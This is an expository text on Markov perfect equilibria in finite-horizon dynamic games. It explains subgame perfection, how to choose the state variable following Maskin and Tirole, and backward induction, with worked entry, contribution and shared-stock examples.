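# Markov perfect equilibria in finite-horizon dynamic games: how to find them by backward induction and verify them with one-shot deviations

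## What a Markov perfect equilibrium is and what must be shown

A Markov perfect equilibrium is a solution concept for games in which several players act over a series of periods and their current choices affect the circumstances they face later. Each player's behaviour depends only on the date and the current circumstances, called the state. No player can do better by behaving differently at any point of the game, whatever has happened before. Economists use the concept mostly to study competition between firms. In *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, I* (Maskin and Tirole, 1988), two firms take turns choosing a capacity, and each firm's choice depends only on the capacity to which its rival is currently committed.

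Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, point out that making strategies depend only on the current state often reduces a large number of equilibria to a few and leaves fewer parameters to estimate from data, and that the resulting models are easy to simulate. However, players who look only at the state cannot reward or punish past conduct that has no bearing on future payoffs, and in some applications those rewards and punishments are what the model is meant to explain.

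### The model

A dynamic game with observed actions has n players, indexed by i, who act in periods t = 1, ..., T. At the start of each period, everyone sees the current state s, which belongs to a finite set S. Each player i then picks an action from a finite set A_i(s) without seeing the others' current choices. Given the resulting action profile a, player i receives the payoff r_i(s,a), and the game moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s,a). Everyone then observes a and s′. After period T, player i collects a terminal payoff g_i(s) that depends on the final state s, such as the scrap value of a firm's plant. In many games this payoff is zero.

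A discount factor δ, greater than 0 and at most 1, sets the weight of later payoffs relative to earlier ones. Seen from period 1, player i's total payoff is

r_i(s_1,a_1) + δ r_i(s_2,a_2) + ... + δ^(T−1) r_i(s_T,a_T) + δ^T g_i(s_(T+1)),

and the player wants the expected value of this sum to be as large as possible. Payoffs, action sets and transition probabilities may all vary with the date, though the notation leaves the date out. The model also covers games in which players take turns. As Maskin and Tirole note, it is enough to give every player who is not really moving in a period a single available action.

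The history h_t consists of all past states and action profiles, together with the current state, at the start of period t. A strategy σ_i for player i assigns to every possible history, including those the strategy itself rules out, a probability distribution over the actions available there. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, gives an example in which player 1 can end the game at once by choosing D. A strategy that begins with D must still specify the action player 1 would take later if the first move had been C. This action matters because whether D is a good choice depends on what would follow C, and player 2's reply to C depends on what player 1 would do next.

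A strategy profile σ lists one strategy for each player, and σ_-i lists the strategies of everyone except i. Write U_i(σ | h_t) for player i's expected discounted payoff from period t onward, measured in period-t terms, if the history so far is h_t and everyone follows σ from then on. A profile is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain at the outset by switching strategy alone:

U_i(σ | h_1) ≥ U_i(τ_i, σ_-i | h_1) for every player i and every alternative strategy τ_i.

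A strategy profile is a subgame perfect equilibrium if the same inequality holds with h_t in place of h_1, for every date t and every history h_t, including histories that it never reaches.

### Why Nash equilibrium is too weak

A game with two moves shows what the stronger condition adds. A challenger decides whether to enter an incumbent's market. If it stays out, the challenger gets 0 and the incumbent 2. If it enters, the incumbent either fights, giving both −1, or accommodates, giving both 1. The payoffs come from Pagnozzi's lecture notes, *Thinking Backwards*. In the notation above, T = 2, δ = 1, the per-period payoffs are zero, and the terminal payoff depends on whether the game ends with no entry, a fight or accommodation. The table gives the challenger's payoff first.

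| | Incumbent plans to fight | Incumbent plans to accommodate |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger stays out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Challenger enters | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

"Enter, accommodate" is a Nash equilibrium, since the challenger's payoff would drop from 1 to 0 if it stayed out, and the incumbent's would drop from 1 to −1 if it fought. "Out, fight" is also a Nash equilibrium, since the challenger would get −1 instead of 0 if it entered, and the incumbent gets 2 whatever it plans because it never gets to act. More generally, any pair of strategies in which the challenger stays out and the incumbent would fight entry with probability at least one half is a Nash equilibrium.

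The profile "out, fight" is not subgame perfect. If the challenger enters, the incumbent gets −1 from fighting and 1 from accommodating, so it accommodates. Fighting would be optimal at that history only if −1 ≥ 1. The challenger stays out only because the incumbent plans to fight, and the incumbent loses nothing by that plan only because it never has to carry it out. "Enter, accommodate" satisfies the required inequality at both decision points and is the only subgame perfect equilibrium. Osborne adds that an incumbent able to commit to fighting in advance would be playing a different game, and the model would have to include that commitment.

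The failure had to occur at a history that the profile does not reach. If a player could gain by deviating after a history that the profile reaches with positive probability, planning that deviation from the start would raise the player's expected payoff, so the profile would not be a Nash equilibrium. Subgame perfection therefore adds requirements to Nash equilibrium only for behaviour off the path of play.

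### The Markov restriction

A player using a Markov strategy chooses an action, possibly at random, based only on the date and the current state. Formally, player i's strategy σ_i is Markov if σ_i(h_t) = σ_i(h′_t) whenever two period-t histories h_t and h′_t end in the same state. A Markov perfect equilibrium is a subgame perfect equilibrium in which every player uses a Markov strategy.

When everyone follows a Markov profile, expected payoffs from period t on depend on the history only through the state in which it ends. Player i's continuation value can therefore carry the state as its argument: V_i,t(s) is the value of U_i(σ | h_t) for any history h_t that ends in s. After the last period, V_i,T+1(s) = g_i(s). A Markov profile σ is a Markov perfect equilibrium if

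V_i,t(s) ≥ U_i(τ_i, σ_-i | h_t)

for every player i, every date t, every state s, every history h_t ending in s and every alternative strategy τ_i.

The alternatives τ_i need not be Markov. A deviating player may condition on the full history of play and must still not gain by deviating. If the definition allowed only Markov deviations, it would describe players who cannot remember the history, which is a different and less interesting claim than that they have no reason to use it.

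A player gains nothing by conditioning on history beyond the current state if the opponents condition only on the state. In the last period, player i's payoff depends on the state and the actions, and the opponents' actions depend on the state, so some best action for player i depends on the state alone. Given that, the same holds one period earlier, and so on back to the start. Maskin and Tirole state the result for their duopoly as a proposition in the 1988 paper. Maskin and Tirole (1987), in *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, III*, explain that a firm has an incentive to use payoff-irrelevant history only if the other firm does. The argument assumes that the state includes everything that affects future payoffs and available actions, so the state must be defined first.

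Neither the Markov property nor subgame perfection implies the other. "Out, fight" is Markov because the incumbent's plan depends only on whether entry has occurred, but it is not subgame perfect because it rests on an empty threat. Now suppose two players play the same one-period game twice, with nothing carried over between the periods, and that game has one equilibrium both like and another both dislike. They can plan to play the good equilibrium in period 2 if both behaved as agreed in period 1, and the bad one otherwise. This profile can be subgame perfect, since either continuation is an equilibrium. It is not Markov, because behaviour in period 2 depends on period 1 actions that no longer affect anyone's payoff.

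### How many alternatives there are

The inequality must hold for every alternative strategy, and even small games have a great many. Suppose a game has two players, two states, three periods, and two actions for each player in every state. It can start in either state and can move to either state after any action profile. Period 1 then has 2 possible histories. Each history branches into 4 action profiles and 2 new states, so period 2 has 16 histories and period 3 has 128. A deterministic strategy picks one of two actions at each of these 146 histories, so each player has 2^146 strategies, or about 9 × 10^43. Randomised alternatives need no separate check, because the payoff from randomising is an average of payoffs from deterministic strategies. With ten periods, there are about 307 million histories, and the number of strategies has more than 92 million digits.

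Since memory does not help against Markov opponents, it is enough to compare the profile with other Markov strategies. This leaves far fewer strategies to check in the three-period game, where a player has 2 × 3 = 6 combinations of state and date and so only 2^6 = 64 deterministic Markov strategies. But a game with 100 states and 20 periods, which is small for applied work, has 2^2000 for each player, too many to check one by one.

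Direct checking is therefore impractical even after the restriction. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*, describe the same burden for games in which players move one at a time, where one must check every alternative strategy for every player in every subgame. The one-shot deviation principle reduces this work. Under conditions that need their own proof, it suffices to test changes of action at a single date and state. This requires 12 comparisons for the three-period game, one for each player at each combination of state and date, and 4,000 for the game with 100 states and 20 periods.

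### Finding an equilibrium and verifying one

"Solving the game" can refer to two tasks. The first is to find an equilibrium when none has been proposed. When the game has a last period T, backward induction does this by solving period T, using the resulting values to solve period T − 1, and continuing back to period 1. Maskin and Tirole use the same construction to show that a Markov perfect equilibrium exists in any finite-horizon game with finite action sets, though players may have to randomise. They keep the strategies Markov by selecting the same Nash equilibrium after all histories that are equivalent for future play.

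The second job is to verify a given profile, whether it comes from a guessed formula, a numerical routine or a published paper. This is usually easier than finding an equilibrium. Once σ_-i is fixed, player i faces an ordinary optimisation problem, so verification splits into n separate problems, one per player. Finding an equilibrium does not split this way, because each player's best action depends on what the others do, so all the actions must be found together.

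Osborne solves the entry game by working back from the incumbent's move, and later lists the game's Nash equilibria and tests each for subgame perfection. The two methods agree but give different information. If a profile fails the test, we learn which player would gain by deviating, and at what date and state (here the incumbent, in period 2, after entry). Passing the test shows that the profile is a subgame perfect equilibrium, but not whether there are others.

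### Where the concept came from

The ideas behind Markov perfect equilibrium are older than the term. Von Neumann and Morgenstern reasoned backward through two-person zero-sum games, and Harold Kuhn gave the argument its general form in a 1953 paper on extensive games. In today's terms, Kuhn's theorem is that every finite game in which players move one at a time and see all earlier moves has a subgame perfect equilibrium. Osborne and Rubinstein prove it by backward induction. Also in 1953, Shapley's *Stochastic Games* introduced games whose state changes at random in response to the players' actions, which Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley proved that the two-player zero-sum version has an equilibrium in strategies that depend only on the state, and Fink later extended the result to many players with arbitrary payoffs,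 according to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*. For a single decision-maker, David Blackwell's "Discounted dynamic programming" (1965) gave conditions under which a plan that depends only on the current state does as well as any other. The same year, Reinhard Selten introduced perfection in a German-language study of oligopoly, to exclude equilibria that prescribe irrational behaviour in parts of the game that play never reaches. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Selten (1975) called his earlier use of "perfect" "premature", renamed the property subgame perfection, and kept the old word for a stricter condition. Maskin and Tirole (1982) circulated the first part of their oligopoly study as an MIT working paper. The term "Markov perfect equilibrium" was in print by 1987, a year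 before that first part appeared in *Econometrica*. Most applied work up to then had chosen its state variables case by case. In 2001 Maskin and Tirole showed how to derive the state from the game's payoffs and action sets.

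## Deciding what the state must contain

The definition of a Markov strategy takes the state as given, so the modeler has to choose it. In some games the choice is easy. When two boats fish the same waters, they need to know how many fish remain, but how the stock reached that size doesn't affect future catches. In other games it is less clear which past events matter, and a strategy profile can be Markov under one definition of the state but not under another. In 2001, Maskin and Tirole gave a rule for choosing the state by sorting histories into groups.

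### Grouping histories

For each period, sort the histories that can occur by its start into groups. The sorting is consistent if it meets two requirements:

- Histories in the same group leave every player with the same available actions from then on.
- If the other players' strategies do not distinguish between histories in the same group, each player has the same preferences over continuation strategies after all of them.

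"The same preferences" includes preferences over gambles, so a player's payoffs after two histories can differ by a positive factor and an added constant and still represent the same preferences. The state is the coarsest consistent sorting of histories, the one with the largest groups.

The requirement on preferences refers to the other players' strategies because what one player needs to know depends on what the others respond to. When the same players play a one-period game twice, it is therefore consistent either to treat each period-2 history as a separate state or to group them all into one, and the rule groups them. A repeated game has only this trivial state. Mailath (2023) points out in *Modeling Strategic Behavior* that in its Markov perfect equilibria, the players play a Nash equilibrium of the one-period game in every period.

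### Why there is only one coarsest grouping

There is a single coarsest consistent sorting because any two consistent sortings, even if neither is coarser than the other, can be combined into a consistent one by merging all groups that overlap. Suppose one sorting puts histories h and h′ together and the other puts h′ and h″ together, so the merged sorting puts all three in the same group. Suppose also that the other players' strategies are the same after every history in a merged group. Player i then has the same preferences after h and h′ because the first sorting is consistent, and the same preferences after h′ and h″ because the second is. Player i's preferences are therefore the same after h and h″, so the merged sorting is consistent.

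Merging all the consistent sortings in this way produces one that is at least as coarse as any of them. At least one consistent sorting always exists, because keeping every history in its own group is consistent. The argument works because each player needs to remember less when the others condition on less.

So far all players have shared one sorting, but Maskin and Tirole describe a game in which they need not. Player 1 chooses A, B or C, and then players 2 and 3 move at the same time. Player 2 faces the same decision problem after A and B but a different one after C. Player 3 faces the same problem after B and C but a different one after A. Each can ignore a distinction that the other needs, but only because neither player's action affects the other's preferences. Maskin and Tirole rule this out with a nondegeneracy condition, which requires that whenever two players move in the same period,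 each can change the other's decision problem. Then if player j's sorting separates h from h′, j can act differently after the two histories in a way that changes what player i wants to do, so i's sorting must separate them too. Without the condition, each player still has a unique coarsest sorting, but these sortings may differ between players.

A similar condition links one period to the next. Suppose player 1 chooses U or D, player 2 moves next, and player 3 moves last. If only player 3's decision problem depends on player 1's choice, the coarsest grouping merges U and D in period 2 but separates them in period 3. The period-3 state then cannot be worked out from the period-2 state and player 2's action, so the transition probabilities P(s′ | s,a) that backward induction needs do not exist. Maskin and Tirole exclude this case by requiring that players who move in period t + 1 can affect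 the decision problems of those who move in period t. Histories in the same group then stay together as long as the same actions follow them. Most economic applications meet the condition. In games that do not, a modeller can keep U and D apart in period 2, although this makes the state larger than player 2 needs.

### A test on payoffs

Comparing every possible sorting would be laborious, and Maskin and Tirole offer a shortcut that looks at two histories at a time. Let f list everyone's actions from period t to the end, and let u_i(h,f) be player i's payoff over the whole game if f follows history h. Two period-t histories h and h′ pass the test if they leave the same actions available and if, for each player i, there are a number α > 0 and a function β such that

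u_i(h′,f) = α u_i(h,f) + β(a_-i) for every f,

where a_-i stands for the other players' actions in period t. Both α and β may differ from player to player.

Multiplying all of player i's payoffs by the same positive number does not change how player i ranks their own actions. Neither does adding a term β(a_-i) that depends only on what the other players do at the same moment, because player i cannot influence those actions. But player i's action may influence what the others do later, so β must not depend on their later actions. In one of Maskin and Tirole's examples, player 1 chooses T or B, and player 2's best response is L to T and R to B. Player 1's payoffs after the two histories differ by a term that subtracts 2 if player 2 plays L and adds 1 if player 2 plays R. Because T leads to L and B leads to R, this term lowers player 1's payoff from T by 3 relative to B, and player 1 prefers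 T after one history and B after the other.

If players who move at the same time can affect each other's decision problems, any two histories that pass the test belong to the same state. The converse, that any two histories in the same state pass the test, holds under two further conditions. First, each player who moves in period t must be able to affect the decision problem of everyone who moves in period t + 1. Second, for any two histories and any fixed play by the others after each, every player who moves must have some way of playing, possibly at random, that gives the same total payoff in both cases.

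When these conditions do not all hold, the test may separate histories that belong together. Suppose player 2's payoffs after A and B differ by a term that depends on what player 3 does afterwards, and player 3's decision problem is the same whatever has happened. A and B fail the test because the term involves a later action. Yet under the coarsest sorting player 3 does not respond to player 2, so the term does not affect player 2's choice, and A and B share a state. This error makes the state larger than necessary but leaves out nothing that matters. A more general test, in which the added term can depend on the others' actions in all remaining periods, can show that two histories must be kept apart. If no α and no such term satisfy the equation, the histories belong to different states.

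### A contribution project

Two players can contribute to a project over two periods. In each period, each player contributes either one unit, at a cost of 2, or nothing. After period 2 the project pays each player 5 if total contributions have reached 3, and nothing otherwise. There is no discounting. The table shows payoffs over the whole game, player 1's first, for each combination of period-1 and period-2 contributions.

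| Period-2 contributions | After (0,0) | After (1,0) | After (0,1) | After (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −2, 0 | 0, −2 | −2, −2 |
| 0, 1 | 0, −2 | −2, −2 | 0, −4 | 3, 1 |
| 1, 0 | −2, 0 | −4, 0 | −2, −2 | 1, 3 |
| 1, 1 | −2, −2 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 1, 1 |

In every row, player 1 gets 2 more after (0,1) than after (1,0), and player 2 gets 2 less, so the equation holds with α = 1 for both players, β = 2 for player 1 and β = −2 for player 2. The only difference between the histories is who has already paid for the first unit. That cost is sunk, so the two histories belong to the same state.

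The history (1,1) does not belong in the same group as (1,0) and (0,1). If player 2 contributes nothing in period 2, contributing raises player 1's payoff from −2 to 1 after (1,1) but lowers it from −2 to −4 after (1,0), and no positive α and β(a_-i) can reverse a ranking. The history (0,0) needs its own group because the project is then out of reach and contributing always loses 2, whereas after every other history player 1 gains by contributing for at least one action of player 2. The period-2 histories therefore form three groups, with totals of 0, 1 and 2, and the state is the cumulative total.

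This conclusion depends on the payoffs. If a player's second unit cost 3 instead of 2, the state would have to record who had paid for the first one. Strictly speaking, the same is true if the second unit costs 2.01. Maskin and Tirole acknowledge that in almost every game in which each player has at least three actions at every move, no two histories are exactly equivalent, so every strategy is Markov. They also show that for almost all finite-horizon games with a given sorting of histories, every Markov perfect equilibrium has another one close to it in any game with slightly different payoffs. A modeller can therefore usually ignore the extra 0.01, solve the simpler game, and treat the solution as an approximation. The result can fail in special cases, such as when a player is exactly indifferent between two actions.

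The coarsest state may also omit information needed to compute values. In a three-period version of the project, a total of 3 or 4 at the start of period 3 means that the project has already succeeded, and a total of 0 means that it can no longer succeed. In both cases a contribution costs 2 and achieves nothing, so preferences are the same and the test groups these totals together, but the continuation values differ by 5. Gitmez (2017), in *Recitation 6 Notes*, gives a more extreme example, in which a consumer decides in each period what fraction x of her wealth A to spend. If her utility is logarithmic, log(xA) = log x + log A, so wealth only adds a constant and all histories are equivalent. Her payoff depends on her wealth even though her strategy need not. For backward induction, the state should therefore be fine enough to determine payoffs and transitions, even if the strategies ignore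 some of the detail.

### Why the date belongs in the state

Maskin and Tirole group the histories of each period separately, so a Markov strategy can always depend on the date. Mailath calls a Markov strategy stationary if it does not depend on the date. Stationary strategies are natural only when the game looks the same from every period onward, which is never the case in a game with a last period.

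In the contribution project, a total of 0 at the start of period 1 leaves time to collect three units. The same total at the start of period 2 does not, so contributing then is a pure loss. A strategy based on the total alone would have to prescribe the same action in both cases. Mailath's fishing example shows how much a last period can change behavior. Two players take fish from a common stock, whatever they leave doubles by the next period, and each player's payoff is the logarithm of the catch. If the game never ends, there is an equilibrium in which each player takes the fraction (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) of the stock in every period, which is one eleventh when δ = 0.9. If there is a last period, fish left at the end are worth nothing, so each player tries to take the whole stock in that period.

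The horizon also affects how much of the past matters at a given date. At the start of period 3 of the contribution project, totals of 0 and 3 share a state if period 3 is the last, but not if there is a period 4, because two periods are enough to raise the total from 0 to 3. Maskin and Tirole observe more generally that players need to remember more when the horizon is longer.

The date can be written as a subscript, as in V_i,t(s), or included as a component of s; the two are equivalent. In *Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discrete Finite-Player and Mean-Field Games* (2025), each player's policy is an explicit function of the current time and all players' positions. With five players, ten possible positions for each and 20 decision dates, such a policy must cover 20 × 10^5, or two million, combinations. Including the date multiplies the number of combinations by 20, and each additional player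 multiplies it by ten.

### States that are too small or too large

A state is too small if it omits something that affects payoffs or transitions. Suppose that in the three-period project we recorded only whether the total was low (0 or 1) or high (2 or more). One unit contributed in period 2 makes the total high if it was 1 but leaves it low if it was 0, so the next state depends on something the current state omits. Payoffs do too, because a high total after period 3 may be 2, which pays nothing, or 3, which pays 5. Solving the game with averages of these numbers could produce a profile that is not an equilibrium. At the start of period 3, a lone contribution gains 3 if the total is exactly 2 and loses 2 if it is already 3, so a player who kept count would do better than one who did not.

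Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis (2024), in *Information Compression in Dynamic Games*, turn this into a definition. Given the other players' strategies, a summary of player i's information is adequate if, together with i's action, it predicts the expected current reward and the probability distribution of next period's summary as accurately as the full history would. Like Maskin and Tirole, they then require the summaries to fit together, so that each player's summary is adequate whenever the others rely on theirs. Their framework extends to private information, where the summary may have to include beliefs. When everyone observes all actions, we can check a state directly by taking several histories that lead to it, applying the same action profile after each, and comparing the rewards and the distributions of the next state. If either differs between histories, the state is missing a variable.

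A state that is too large does less harm. An equilibrium computed with it is still subgame perfect, but the computation takes longer, and past events that no longer affect anyone's payoffs can influence what players do. Tang and colleagues give a small example. In period 1, Alice chooses 0 or 1, and she gains that amount while Bob loses it. In period 2, Bob chooses −1 or 1, which is added to Alice's payoff and doesn't change his own. Alice's choice doesn't affect Bob's options or preferences in period 2. If Bob's action cannot depend on her choice, Alice chooses 1 and Bob ends up with −1. If the state includes her choice, there is another equilibrium in which Bob plays 1 after 0 and −1 after 1. Alice then chooses 0, which gives her a total of 1 instead of the 0 she would get by choosing 1, and Bob loses nothing.

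Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, find the same effect in an entry game that never ends, in which an incumbent faces a new challenger every period. The incumbent fights entry with probability one half regardless of history, which leaves challengers indifferent between entering and staying out. Each challenger stays out unless the incumbent accommodated entry in the previous period. After accommodation, the next challenger enters with a probability that makes the incumbent indifferent between fighting and accommodating. If the state includes last period's outcome, this is a Markov perfect equilibrium in which no challenger enters. Maskin and Tirole's rule excludes that outcome from the state, and the only Markov perfect equilibrium then has entry and accommodation in every period. Gitmez notes that if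 the state were the whole history, every strategy would be Markov "in an uninteresting way".

If a profile prescribes different actions at two states that pass the affine test, that is a sign that the state contains too much. Mailath distinguishes the state, which describes the environment and stays the same whichever strategies we consider, from variables that describe a particular strategy profile, such as "the players are now punishing each other". Putting such a variable into the state would make that profile Markov by definition.

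Players can base threats even on a correctly chosen state. Gitmez points out that if the fish stock grows without randomness, the players can agree to catch everything tomorrow unless the stock is exactly 137. The stock is payoff-relevant, but it is also evidence of whether someone has overfished. Random variation in the stock sometimes makes such threats unworkable, but this isn't guaranteed.

### Goals that depend on the whole path

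A state that describes the physical situation completely can still be too small, because payoffs may depend on how the players got there. Suppose the three-period project fails if any period passes without a contribution. A total of 2 at the start of period 3 may come from one unit in each earlier period, or from two units in period 1 and none in period 2, in which case the project has already failed. Adding a yes-or-no entry to the state for "a period has passed without a contribution" distinguishes these two histories.

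*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) makes this repair systematic for agents that learn by playing. Each player has a goal written in a temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "eventually" and "always", and tries to maximize, or in some cases minimize, the probability that the goal is met. For example, the goal might be that an intruder makes a breach at some point without any collision along the way. The positions on the map do not show whether a collision occurred earlier, but an automaton, a device with a fixed list of conditions and a rule for moving between them, can keep the record. It needs three conditions here: no breach or collision so far, a breach but no collision, and a collision. The automaton updates after every move, and the goal is met if the game ends in the second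 condition.

The enlarged state is (s, m, t), where s is the original state, m lists the current condition of every player's automaton, and t is the number of periods that have passed. After an action profile a, the new s′ follows the original probabilities P(s′ | s,a), each automaton moves according to the facts that hold in s′, and t increases by one. Rewards are zero until the game ends. A player who wants the goal to succeed then receives 1 if it has succeeded and 0 if not, and a player who wants it to fail receives 1 if it has failed and 0 if not. This terminal payoff depends on the past only through the final m, and its expected value is the probability of the outcome the player wants. The state includes t because the game has a last period and the rule for stopping earlier may depend on the date.

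Adalat and colleagues prove that, when strategies depend only on (s, m, t), each goal has the same chance of success in the original and enlarged games, and each player gains the same amount from switching to another such strategy. Each history of the original game corresponds to exactly one history of the enlarged game, because the history determines s, m and t. These strategies therefore give the same action probabilities in both games and, by induction, the same probabilities for whole histories. As in any game with an adequate state, a player gains nothing more from a longer memory against opponents who use such strategies.

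Including the automata and the move count in the state enlarges the state space. With 100 original states, two players whose automata have three conditions each, and a horizon of 20 moves, the enlarged game has 100 × 3 × 3 × 21 = 18,900 states. In the worst case, the time needed to build an automaton grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, though existing tools take milliseconds for simple goals. Some of the enlarged states may be redundant. For example, once a collision has permanently settled every player's goal, positions on the map no longer affect any payoff, and those that leave the same actions available can be merged under the affine test.

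## Working backward from the last period to compute values and strategies

Once the state is adequate, backward induction turns a dynamic game into a series of static ones. In the last period, the players have no later decisions to consider. In every earlier period, the values already computed represent the players' payoffs from the rest of the game.

### The one-stage game

Suppose we already know V_i,t+1(s′), the value to player i of starting period t + 1 in state s′, for every player and every state. If the players choose the action profile a in state s at date t, player i gets r_i(s,a) now and a discounted expected value later. The sum is

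Q_i,t(s,a) = r_i(s,a) + δ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s,a) V_i,t+1(s′).

The one-stage game at date t and state s is the static game in which player i chooses from A_i(s) and receives Q_i,t(s,a) from action profile a. Future play adds a single number to each player's payoff from each action profile, however many periods remain.

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Set V_i,T+1(s) = g_i(s) for every player i and state s, and start with t = T.
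2. For every state s, calculate Q_i,t(s,a) for every player and action profile.
3. Pick a Nash equilibrium of each of these one-stage games, and let each player's strategy at (s,t) be that player's part of the equilibrium.
4. Record player i's expected payoff in the chosen equilibrium as V_i,t(s).
5. If t is greater than 1, reduce it by one and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, presents essentially this procedure. Kearns, Mansour and Singh (2013), in *Fast Planning in Stochastic Games*, treat it as a generalisation of value iteration, the standard backward calculation for a single decision-maker. A single decision-maker can compare actions one by one and keep the one with the highest value, but with several players, step 3 needs the whole table of everyone's payoffs.

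A one-stage game may have more than one Nash equilibrium, so Kearns and colleagues give the algorithm a "Nash selection function", a fixed rule that picks one equilibrium from any static game. They prove that any such rule produces an equilibrium of the full game from any starting state. The values in step 4 must come from the same equilibrium as the strategies in step 3. Otherwise, strategies for earlier periods would be based on payoffs that later play doesn't produce. The choice of equilibrium may vary with the date and the state but not with the rest of the history.

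The number of one-stage games is the number of states times the number of periods. The earlier game with two states has 6 one-stage games over three periods and 20 over ten, far fewer than its histories. The work needed to solve each one depends on the type of game. When two players have directly opposed payoffs, each can be solved as a linear program, and *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (2023) notes that the whole calculation takes polynomial time.

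### Two players and a shared stock

Two players share a stock, such as a fishery, that is either intact or gone. While it is intact, each player chooses either to restrain or to take. The current payoffs are as follows, with player 1's first.

| | Player 2 restrains | Player 2 takes |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Player 1 takes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The game has three periods, with δ = 0.9 and a terminal payoff of zero whether or not the stock survives. The stock survives to the next period only if both players restrain. Once it is gone, the players have no choices left and get 0 in every remaining period, so the value of that state is 0 at every date. That leaves three one-stage games to solve, one for each period when the stock still exists. The table shows one player's payoffs in each; the other player's are symmetric.

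| Period | Both restrain | Take while the other restrains | Restrain while the other takes | Both take | Equilibrium chosen | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Both take | 2 |
| 2 | 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.8 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Both restrain | 4.8 |
| 1 | 3 + 0.9 × 4.8 = 7.32 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Both restrain | 7.32 |

A surviving stock has no value after period 3, so only current payoffs count in that period. A player who takes gets 4 instead of 3 if the other player restrains, and 2 instead of 1 if the other player takes. Both players therefore take, and each gets 2, although each would get 3 if both restrained.

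In period 2, an intact stock has a future value of 2. Players receive this value, discounted to 1.8, only if both restrain, because any other combination of actions destroys the stock. Against a player who restrains, taking yields 4 and restraining yields 4.8, so restraint by both is an equilibrium. Taking by both is also an equilibrium, but this calculation uses restraint by both. In period 1, against a player who restrains, restraining yields 7.32 and taking yields 4, so restraint by both is again an equilibrium.

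Each player's resulting strategy is to restrain in periods 1 and 2 if the stock is intact and to take in period 3. Under these strategies, each player receives payoffs of 3, 3 and 2 in the three periods. The discounted sum is 3 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 2 = 7.32, which matches the value computed by backward induction.

### How patient the players must be

A player who takes while the other restrains gains 1 immediately and loses the discounted value of an intact stock next period. Restraint by both is therefore an equilibrium at date t exactly when

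δ V_i,t+1(intact) ≥ 1.

An intact stock is worth 2 in period 3, so the condition for period 2 is 2δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/2. If it holds and the players restrain in period 2, the value at the start of that period is 3 + 2δ, which is at least 4, so the condition for period 1 holds strictly. At δ = 1/2, a player in period 2 gets 4 from either action and has no reason to switch.

If δ is below 1/2, taking is better in period 2 whatever the other player does. Both players take, so the value of an intact stock in period 2 is 2. The players then face the same choice in period 1 as in period 2, and both take again. Each extra period added at the beginning repeats this choice, so the threshold is 1/2 for any game of this kind with at least two periods.

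Because payoffs and transitions don't vary with the date, the value depends only on how many periods are left. We can therefore extend the three-period solution to four periods by adding one period at the front, which gives a value of 3 + 0.9 × 7.32 = 9.588. If the players restrain themselves until the last period, the value of an intact stock with k periods left is 30 − 28 × 0.9^(k−1). For k = 20 this is about 26.2.

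The players restrain only because taking destroys the stock, which they will want later. If the stock always survived, future payoffs would be the same for all four combinations of actions, so taking would remain the better choice in every period. The values would then be 2, 3.8 and 5.42 for periods 3, 2 and 1. Each player would get less from an indestructible stock (5.42) than from one they can destroy (7.32).

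The same thing happens if the incumbent in the entry game faces a new challenger in each of twenty markets, one after another. In the last market, the incumbent accommodates entry. Fighting in the nineteenth therefore cannot deter the last challenger, so the incumbent accommodates there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier market. Game theorists call this the chain-store paradox, after a 1978 paper by Selten, because one might expect the incumbent to fight early challengers to deter later ones.

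Restraint also depends on the probability q that the stock survives when just one player takes. With everything else unchanged and δ = 0.9, taking against restraint in period 2 pays 4 + 1.8q, while restraint against restraint pays 4.8, so restraint by both is an equilibrium only if q ≤ 4/9. If q = 1/2, taking pays more than restraint whether the other player restrains (4.9 against 4.8) or takes (2 against 1.9). Both players therefore take in period 2, and in period 1 for the same reason, so the stock's greater chance of survival lowers the value of the game to each player from 7.32 to 2.

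### Why the computed values are the players' true payoffs

The algorithm labels V_i,t(s) a value, but so far it is only a number that step 4 has stored. We need to show that player i really does expect this payoff from date t onward if everyone follows the computed strategies σ. In the notation for expected payoffs, the claim is that

U_i(σ | h_t) = V_i,t(s)

for every player i, every date t and every history h_t that ends in state s.

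The proof is by induction, going backward. After period T, player i collects g_i(s), which is how step 1 defines V_i,T+1(s), so the claim holds at T + 1. Now suppose it holds at t + 1, and take any history h_t that ends in s. The players independently draw their actions from the probabilities that σ assigns to state s at date t. Write σ_t(a | s) for the resulting probability of the action profile a. Player i gets r_i(s,a), and the game moves to s′ with probability P(s′ | s,a). By the induction hypothesis, player i then expects V_i,t+1(s′), whatever the history leading up to s′. Averaging over actions and next states gives

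U_i(σ | h_t) = Σ_a σ_t(a | s) [r_i(s,a) + δ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s,a) V_i,t+1(s′)].

The expression in square brackets is Q_i,t(s,a), so the right-hand side is player i's expected payoff in the one-stage game, which is V_i,t(s) by step 4. The claim therefore holds at t, and repeating the argument shows that it holds in every period back to period 1.

The argument requires an adequate state and Markov strategies. If either condition fails, two histories ending in s could have different true values, and a single V_i,t(s) could not equal both.

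The proof does not require the players' actions to form a Nash equilibrium, so the same equation gives the payoffs of any Markov profile. We can therefore also use it to test a proposed profile.

### Why there is always an equilibrium to find

Step 3 requires each one-stage game to have a Nash equilibrium. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has one if players may randomise.

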